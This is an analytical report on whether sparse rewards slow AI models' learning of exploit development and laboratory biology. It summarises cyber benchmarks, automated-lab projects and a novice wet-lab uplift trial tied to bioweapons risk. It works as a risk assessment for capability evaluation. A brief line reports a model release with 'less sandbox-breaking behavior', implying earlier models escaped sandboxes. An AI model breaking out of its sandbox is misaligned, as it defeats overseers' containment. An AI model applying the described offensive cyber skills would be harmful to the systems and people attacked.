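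Researchers could test this directly on a harmless task with a known real outcome, such as mathematics problems with a hidden answer key. They would train some copies of a model on the real outcome and others on substitutes of varying accuracy, then compare all the copies on the real outcome throughout training. If the substitute-trained copies stayed far behind at their best, even with good graders, that would support the idea of a natural brake. If they came close with a mediocre grader, that would be strong evidence against it. Researchers would also need to train a copy on a meaningless reward for comparison, because Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier research in which models improved substantially even with a spurious reward.

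When a skill's outcomes are slow or costly to measure, researchers could check only the attempts that the substitute scores highest. A substitute may separate good attempts from bad ones quite well but fail to separate excellent attempts from good ones. If the top-scoring attempts don't actually succeed more often than good ones, further training on that score is unlikely to add much real skill.

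## Did exploit development resist learning?

Language models made little progress on exploit development for a while, then improved quickly. In February 2026, the best models could find many weaknesses in software but could almost never turn one into a working attack. By April, Anthropic had a model that often could, and the company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. This is a useful test of the argument that sparse rewards slow the learning of dangerous capabilities, because success was rare but easy to check.

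Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both skills. Models did not learn them at the same pace.

### Rare success that a computer can check

To write a working exploit, several steps have to succeed in order, and an attempt that fails at any of them may end in a crash or in nothing at all. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at writing exploits without human help.

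The reward for exploit development is sparse but well defined, because checking an exploit is much easier than writing one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each target contains a newly generated secret that an agent can get only by breaking in. If the agent submits the right secret, the attack worked. A second model then reads the record of the attempt to check whether the agent used the assigned weakness. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic announced in April, captured 226 secrets but used the assigned weakness for only 157 of them. That difference matters to researchers measuring a particular skill, but a real attacker would accept any way in.

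Successful attempts in ExploitGym took between 18 and 63 minutes on average, depending on the model, and more than 100 model calls. That is slower than attempting a mathematics problem but much faster than running a biology laboratory experiment.

Discovery is easier to reward than exploit development because models succeed at it more often and, for many kinds of weakness, an automatic tool can confirm the success. Anthropic reported 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed every one. Models learned discovery first and exploit development later, as they would if sparse rewards slowed learning.

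### From two exploits to 181

The best-known comparison uses vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in 29 more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the number of attempts as 250, so the success rate rose from 0.8% to 72.4%.

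The test was easier than a real attack. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test left out the browser's outer layers of protection. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and no outside group had replicated the result.

Most of the successes came from very few bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, the model received 50 groups of crashes, so it could concentrate on the most promising ones. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4% and Opus 4.6's to about zero. Much of the ninety-fold improvement therefore came from two bugs that Opus 4.6 almost never exploited and Mythos Preview exploited routinely. The much smaller rise on the remaining bugs, from about zero to 4.4%, is better evidence of a general skill.

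Mythos Preview also succeeded much less often when it had to find its own weaknesses. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and grades the worst crash on five levels, with the fifth being complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten targets, or about one run in 700. Many of the other targets may have had no exploitable weakness, so this rate can't be compared directly with the Firefox result. But starting from a known crash leaves a model with fewer steps to a working exploit.

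Even Opus 4.6 succeeded in nearly one of every 100 attempts, so RL would have had some successes to reinforce on the easiest bugs, though perhaps none on the rest.

### Tests from outside Anthropic

ExploitGym covers far more software than the Firefox test. It contains 898 real weaknesses, all since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents had two hours for each weakness.

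| Model | Working exploits (of 898) | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 104 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 67 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 76 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 118 minutes |

The change looks more gradual here. OpenAI's models went from 54 to 120 between versions, whereas Anthropic's went from 15 to 157, so some of the suddenness may come from which models Anthropic released and when. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, but its attempts were much shorter, so a low score may partly reflect short attempts.

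The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses allow the required kind of attack at all, so the success rates understate how well the models did. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable cases. However, the rates also overstate performance in one way, because the main runs had standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues found that switching them on reduced success substantially, though not to zero. University researchers designed the test, but it is not fully independent of the companies because Anthropic helped to run two of its own models.

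Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program checks each attempt for 16 capabilities on the way to a full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full exploits for 21 of the 41. No other model achieved one with the same supporting software. GPT-5.5 achieved two with different, proprietary software. Its average score was 5.51 out of 16, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. David Brumley, one of the benchmark's creators, warned against extrapolating from this one heavily audited engine to other software, such as web applications.

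The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested longer attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

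Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI explains that some commentators had thought the two models equally good because several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

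Being ahead of the trend in earlier security scores doesn't rule out a brake, because the brake argument compares exploit development with skills that are easier to reward, such as ordinary programming. Exploit development did lag behind those skills, but only briefly. Opus 4.6 could already find and repair faults well when its exploits almost always failed.

### Learning without explicit training

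Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working autonomously.

If that is right, it counts against premise 3 of the brake argument, which holds that a model cannot get the skill by another route. It is evidence that skills transfer, not that a model can learn without reward. Training on code is itself RL on checkable tasks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A model that learns to read a large program, run it, work out why it misbehaved and try again has practised much of what exploit development requires. It may never have been rewarded for a full exploit, but it was probably rewarded many times for the component skills.

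The word "explicitly" also suggests only that Anthropic did not set out to teach exploit development. Training could still have included security articles in the pretraining text, or programming exercises that happened to involve similar faults. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder reported that it solved 71.4% of AISI's expert security tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview, and that AISI concluded the skill was a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. GPT-5.5's result makes it less likely that the skill depended on something specific to Anthropic's training, but AISI's tests don't show how either model learned it.

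Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately left out such training, as it had with Opus 4.8, and the model's security skills improved anyway. The table gives a rough comparison of Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest security model at the time, using figures from Quartz and the security company MindFort.

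| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found in open-source software | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits in the same test | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits in the Firefox test | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Average score on ExploitBench (of 16) | 10.14 | 10.80 |

General training seems to have been enough for the model to learn discovery and much of exploit development. Its success rate on the Firefox test was 52.4%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

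The missing security training may not explain the rest of the gap, although SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. Opus 5 was also the cheaper model, and Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview reached its level without explicit training. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours. A general weakness at long tasks would explain that result just as well as a lack of security training would.

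The Chinese developer Z.ai did train its GLM-5.3 model for this skill by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit, whereas GLM-5.1 had solved 4 with a two-hour limit. The extra time and general improvements to the model must explain some of that increase. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Mythos 5 solved 247 with a six-hour limit.

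*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at exploits in Anthropic's own tests. One developer reported direct practice and the other reported none, yet their models reached similar levels. The companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure what the practice added. A controlled test, such as OpenAI's experiment with training a model directly for risky skills, is better suited to that.

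GLM-5.3 is also evidence about how long any delay lasts once one company's model has the skill. AISI had found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models on security tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by about 5 months. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview.

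### A less certain jump in discovery

Mythos Preview may not have been much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI later counted more than 3.5 times as many such reports in June as in any month before the announcement. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to organisations that would search their software, and more searching would have found more weaknesses even with an older model.

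The best evidence against a large jump comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at discovery. Alternatively, the earlier checks may have left little to find in curl, in which case an excellent tool would have found little more than a good one.

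Deciding how much a weakness matters is also harder to score than confirming that it exists. Mythos Preview found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them, probably not a random selection, and confirmed 90.8%. Of 27 published cases with a formal identifier, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated the severity of one. Only one of the eight it had rated "Critical" kept that rating. Severity depends on how people set up and use the software, which is difficult to judge from the code. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, so even human judges seem to differ. The reward for training a model to find "important" weaknesses would therefore be partly ill-defined.

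Results from November suggest that discovery has kept improving. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's newest security model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. A model might remember some of these, a problem that Carlini and colleagues had raised about tests on known vulnerabilities. Memory is a poor explanation for the results at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, where an engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

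Progress on exploits slowed after April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, reported that the model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5. The tests may explain some of this slowdown, since a model that already succeeds in 88.4% of attempts can't improve its score much.

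### Did the near-zero scores give any warning?

A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was still writing, correctly, that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. But neither that comparison nor the Firefox score was much help in predicting how well the next model would exploit vulnerabilities.

The lock arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally difficult steps. An overall success rate of 0.8% means the model gets each step right about 62% of the time, and a rate of 72.4% means about 97%. The model would have been fairly competent at every step while its score was still close to zero. Real exploits do not divide so neatly, but on any task that needs a long run of correct steps, the overall success rate will stay low while the model improves at the individual steps.

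Scores for partial progress are more informative than completion rates. On AISI's simulated network, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. The completion rate rose from zero to 30% between the two models, but the average number of steps rose by only about a third. Someone who knew only Opus 4.6's average could have guessed that a complete attack was not far off.

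Partial credit does not always help, though. On Anthropic's five-level scale, Opus 4.6 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and both scored near the second level. ExploitBench would have been more informative, but it did not launch until May. Opus 4.6 was among the first models to get beyond triggering a weakness there.

Anthropic's researchers also measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The total had been rising steadily for a year, doubling every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months after that. The researchers had expected the growth to level off. The newest version of the test has only 12 cases, so one valuable contract can change the total a lot, but the total can still rise before a model is able to solve every case.

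AISI correctly forecast that models would improve at security tasks, but it underestimated how fast. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was a single break from the trend or the start of a new one, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

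Evaluators could also have looked at pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. At 0.8% per attempt, that chance is 55% for 100 independent attempts, though the real figure for Opus 4.6 would vary greatly from bug to bug.

Automatic checks that record partial progress can help evaluators see a skill coming, but they can also serve as intermediate rewards for teaching it. Bugcrowd released ExploitBench alongside RL environments, and its chief executive described the two as complementary, with the benchmark used to measure models and the environments used to improve them.

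## Can models learn laboratory biology from experimental results?

Models can use experimental results to improve a laboratory procedure, but laboratories produce far too few results for the mass practice that taught models to write proofs. A failed exploit usually takes an hour or two of computing, while a failed biology experiment can take weeks and may have failed for a reason unrelated to the idea under test. In the published projects, much of what the models contributed seems to have come from their training text.

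### Slow, noisy and hard to interpret

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, unlike the quick and nearly free checks available in mathematics. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) points out that cells grow and respond on their own schedules, so extra computing power does not shorten this part of the delay. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider real experiments prohibitively expensive even for testing models, which takes far fewer attempts than training them.

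These problems appeared even in a favourable case. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio chose a benign version of the task with a clear numerical goal and results within one or two days. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants, scientists tested them by counting the bacterial colonies that grew, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. Every variant received a graded score, so the reward was not sparse.

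But each score came from a single measurement. When the scientists retested the eight best variants, many of the gains shrank. This usually happens when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores. If all 44 variants in the main series worked equally well and random error had a standard deviation of 30%, the best-looking variant would appear about two-thirds better than it was. Averaging four measurements of each variant would halve the error but use four times as many reactions. OpenAI thinks one family of variants gave such erratic results that a single lucky result could carry it into later rounds.

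It is also hard to tell from a score for the whole procedure which change mattered. One successful variant added two proteins, and the scientists had to run further experiments without one or both to find out whether both were necessary. Together the proteins made the procedure 2.6 times as efficient, but either one alone made it worse than the original. A learner that changed one thing at a time and kept only the improvements would have rejected both.

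Equipment can fail too. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article, describes AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a test in which seven models directed real automated laboratories. In 20 runs, the equipment began to dispense the wrong volumes partway through, and the models got back to the target in only 12. Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing old and new data until the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered. A software environment can also have faults, but a developer can usually reset it and run the same attempt again.

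### Thousands of experiments against millions of proofs

The table compares published counts of scored attempts. The laboratory projects tested or used existing models, while the two computer-based projects trained models with RL.

| Project | Scored attempts | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on cloning | 57 | Five rounds of one to two days, plus one separate round |
| AISLE, solution chemistry | 4,079 | About 11 minutes of machine time each |
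| GPT-5 on protein production | More than 36,000 | Six rounds |
| Key-and-hammer puzzle, one standard run | 102,400 | Checked by computer |
| Bailey and colleagues' Lean proofs | About 8 million | At least about 200 rounds, checked by computer |

The cloning project's schedule allowed at most ten reactions a day. At that pace, 8 million attempts would take about 2,200 years. The AISLE team chose cheap, quick experiments on the colour and acidity of solutions, but one machine would still need about 170 years to run 8 million of them.

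Time per attempt explains only part of this difference. Most models in ExploitGym spent more than an hour on each exploit attempt, which is longer than an AISLE experiment took. The larger difference is that a developer can run thousands of copies of a software environment at once, whereas every additional laboratory needs machines, materials and staff.

The protein project shows how far a large automated laboratory can narrow the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper mixtures for making protein without living cells. According to DeepTech深科技, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40% from the previous best.

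In the illustration based on the key-and-hammer experiment, 35 successful groups would require about that many attempts at a success rate of one in 1,000. So the number of scores alone would not rule out RL on a skill at which a base model already succeeds that often. However, the results came in six batches, so GPT-5 had only five chances to change its approach. The results also all concerned one procedure, and a model that practised only on protein mixtures might learn little about planning other experiments.

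A model can learn from experimental results in its prompt or through training. In the cloning project, GPT-5 adjusted its proposals using earlier results in its prompt, but its weights did not change, so a new conversation without those results would start with the same knowledge as before. RL would make the lesson permanent by updating the weights, but it generally needs many more scored attempts.

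### Reading results and choosing experiments

A model that directs its own experiments has to read the results correctly before it can learn from them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests this skill on 100 routine tasks. The tasks use raw data, such as photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. Benchmarks that rely on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

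According to DeepTech深科技, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Some of Astra's mistakes would have serious consequences in an automated experiment. In one task, it correctly separated two patterns in the data but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. The cloning project used colony counts as the score, so a model that made this mistake there would learn from an inaccurate reward. OpenAI warned that a higher score does not make a model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

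LabBench, which the start-up Gamow Labs published in September 2026, tests whether agents can decide what a laboratory should do next. Reilly and colleagues built 20 tasks from private records of drug discovery and genomics projects. Each task gives an agent the evidence a laboratory had when it made a decision, but not the decision itself. The agent chooses a next step, and a grader marks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory did.

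GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33% to 49%). The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. All five tended to fail the same criteria, and 182 of the 406 were met by none of them.

Agents did better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. However, Astra met 52% of the criteria on the central decisions, so the agents' judgement was not uniformly poor.

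Reilly and colleagues then selected five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Each sentence pointed Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and Astra got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the test that the laboratory thought most important but ranked it second. The sentence added to that task was an instruction to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

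This suggests that Astra had the biological knowledge but did not reliably recognise which evidence mattered most. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answer. In a live project, nobody knows which sentence to add, and working that out is a large part of the skill. The evidence is also thin, with only five decisions and one run of each hinted task. On one task, the total score rose only from 35% to 40% even though the central decision changed.

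RL could build on that knowledge only if Astra sometimes made the right choice without a hint. LabBench can't show whether that happens because it ran each agent only once per task, but repeated runs without hints could.

The test also does not require new experiments each time. Once a laboratory has recorded a decision, any number of models can attempt it, and Astra took a median of five minutes per task. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes turning existing laboratory data into tasks that models can attempt and learn from. Benchling sells software to laboratories, and Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so both have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, developers can avoid part of the delay of running experiments by reusing existing data.

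Laboratory records are a weak basis for scoring a model's choices because they usually show what happened after the choice the laboratory made, but not what would have happened after a different one. A model might learn to imitate a laboratory's habits, including its mistakes. Benchling acknowledges this when it describes separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem with simulated experiments built from real laboratory records, which introduces the usual risks of scoring a model on a substitute for real results.

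### What automated laboratories have changed

Robots can already do some of the physical work. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents what the company calls building blocks for autonomous laboratories. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's system designs molecules, plans experiments for a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises the next round. The system keeps a digital copy of the workbench that tracks the robot's position, the liquid in each container and the remaining supplies. It checks every plan against this copy before the robot moves, and keeps video and a log of each action.

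These records should make failures more informative. If a robot ran out of liquid, researchers can discard the result instead of blaming the design. But records don't replace well-chosen controls. In one round of screening, Google's system identified molecules that seemed better, but a control experiment showed that they did not recognise their target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the control, it would have kept optimising for the wrong property. Google still calls the system a research prototype, and scientists review its designs and supervise the robot.

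In the cloning project, a robot ran one of GPT-5's early variants alongside the original procedure. The variant was 2.13 times as efficient as the original when the robot did the work and 2.39 times when people did. The robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did from either procedure, so a large fault in the equipment had little effect on the relative score. GRPO also scores attempts relative to each other, so an error that affects every attempt equally doesn't change its scores.

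*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that most automated laboratories speed up only the execution of experiments. A person still has to decide whether a proposed experiment is feasible, useful and informative. Judging by the LabBench results, a current model given that decision would often choose the wrong experiment to run first, which wastes more time the longer each experiment takes.

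Scientists' accounts suggest that automation has not kept up with the supply of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

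The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog also doesn't prove that experiments haven't sped up, because it would grow whenever ideas came faster than tests. A model that learns from results, though, gets no score for a hypothesis until it is tested. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation still covers few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

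### How much can text replace experiments?

The cloning project allows a rough comparison between what GPT-5 knew beforehand and what it learned from feedback. Over five rounds with feedback, it found a variant that made joining DNA 2.6 times as efficient. For the next step, getting the DNA into bacteria, it proposed 13 changes at once, before seeing any results. The best one raised efficiency 36-fold. Together the two changes produced a 79-fold gain, so most of the gain came from the step on which GPT-5 had no experimental feedback.

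This doesn't show that feedback was useless, because the two steps may have differed in how much room they left for improvement. The strongest candidate on retesting came from the fifth round, which could mean that GPT-5 had learned from the earlier rounds or that it had had more tries. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by running another five rounds without showing GPT-5 the results. Scientists still needed the laboratory to find out which of the 13 proposals worked, but 13 experiments were enough because the proposals were good to begin with.

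Pretraining text provides this starting point by recording decades of slow feedback from other people's experiments. Biologists already knew the two proteins in GPT-5's joining method, although OpenAI knew of no earlier method that had used them together. A model that has read about both proteins can propose the pair without first testing each one separately, which would have led it to reject them.

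Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, so a model's training data may contain little about plausible ideas that did not work. According to DeepTech深科技, Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to collect such missing data, including failed results, in its own automated laboratories and use it to improve models. Written knowledge also leaves out much of the manual skill that laboratory work requires, which matters when the model's user is a novice.

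Slow feedback therefore seems to substantially hinder models from learning laboratory biology by trial and error, but it hinders them much less in improving well-documented procedures with quick, measurable results. It probably holds models back most where an experiment takes weeks or needs animals and where few people have published anything similar, because a model then has too few results to learn from and little text to use instead.

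## Do language models help novices do laboratory work?

Language models help novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but much less, if at all, with completing work in a physical laboratory. In the largest public trial, in the summer of 2025, 5.2% of novices with models completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Wrong advice from the models explains many of the failures, although some people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. Newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

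### Know-how that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have trouble writing down or teaching because it comes from experience. A biologist may see that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to list the signs. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times under supervision.

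Some researchers think the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley collected an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says people often make the mistake of thinking biological weapons are easy to make because laboratory equipment is openly sold for peaceful uses. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly describes the move from design to physical testing as a "significant pinch point".

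Sparse rewards limit what a model learns, whereas a lack of tacit knowledge limits what a person can do with the model's help.

Other researchers think the obstacle is much smaller. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user, but examples without a comparison group cannot show how much the models added. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

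Jia and colleagues argue that many people can learn these skills, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer living systems. But most of those students had teachers and well-run laboratories, so their success doesn't show how far a novice working alone would get.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

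The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested people in roughly that position. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols or help from staff, and had to work out which materials they needed.

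The models included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with their safety classifiers switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Three "core" tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The trial also included a warm-up task and a measurement task.

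| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (additional) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

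The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the exact rates were 68.8% and 55.3% (P=0.059). That is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but the test looked only for a benefit, and the P-value would roughly double in a test that also allowed for harm. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P=0.025). This is still fairly weak evidence, because the comparison leaves out everyone who stopped coming and the researchers tested several tasks besides cell culture.

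### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. At the planned rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

If the models had doubled the odds of success, about 9 or 10 of the 77 people with models would have finished, on average, instead of about 5. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the models had tripled the odds, about 13 people would have finished, and the chance of detecting the difference would have been 73%. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

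Chance also mattered because success was concentrated in a few unusually able people, and the comparison depended a good deal on which group they happened to join. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other.

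In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. Most expected a clear benefit.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, who have strong track records (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
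| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, though the groups were too small to rank with confidence. They expected novices to do several times better, even without models, than the novices actually did. People with long laboratory experience apparently underestimated how hard the work would be for a beginner.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. It was reasonable to abandon their estimate of 27% for 2025 models despite the trial's low statistical power, because four successes among 77 people would be very unlikely at that rate. Their expectation that a year of progress in models would add only about two percentage points is harder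 to justify.

### Progress short of completion

Measures of partial progress suggest that the language models helped a little. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that novices with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at all. The interval's upper limit makes a benefit as large as threefold unlikely in the laboratory.

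The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. The models probably helped people get started, for instance by suggesting an approach and listing what to ask for. In cell culture, people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

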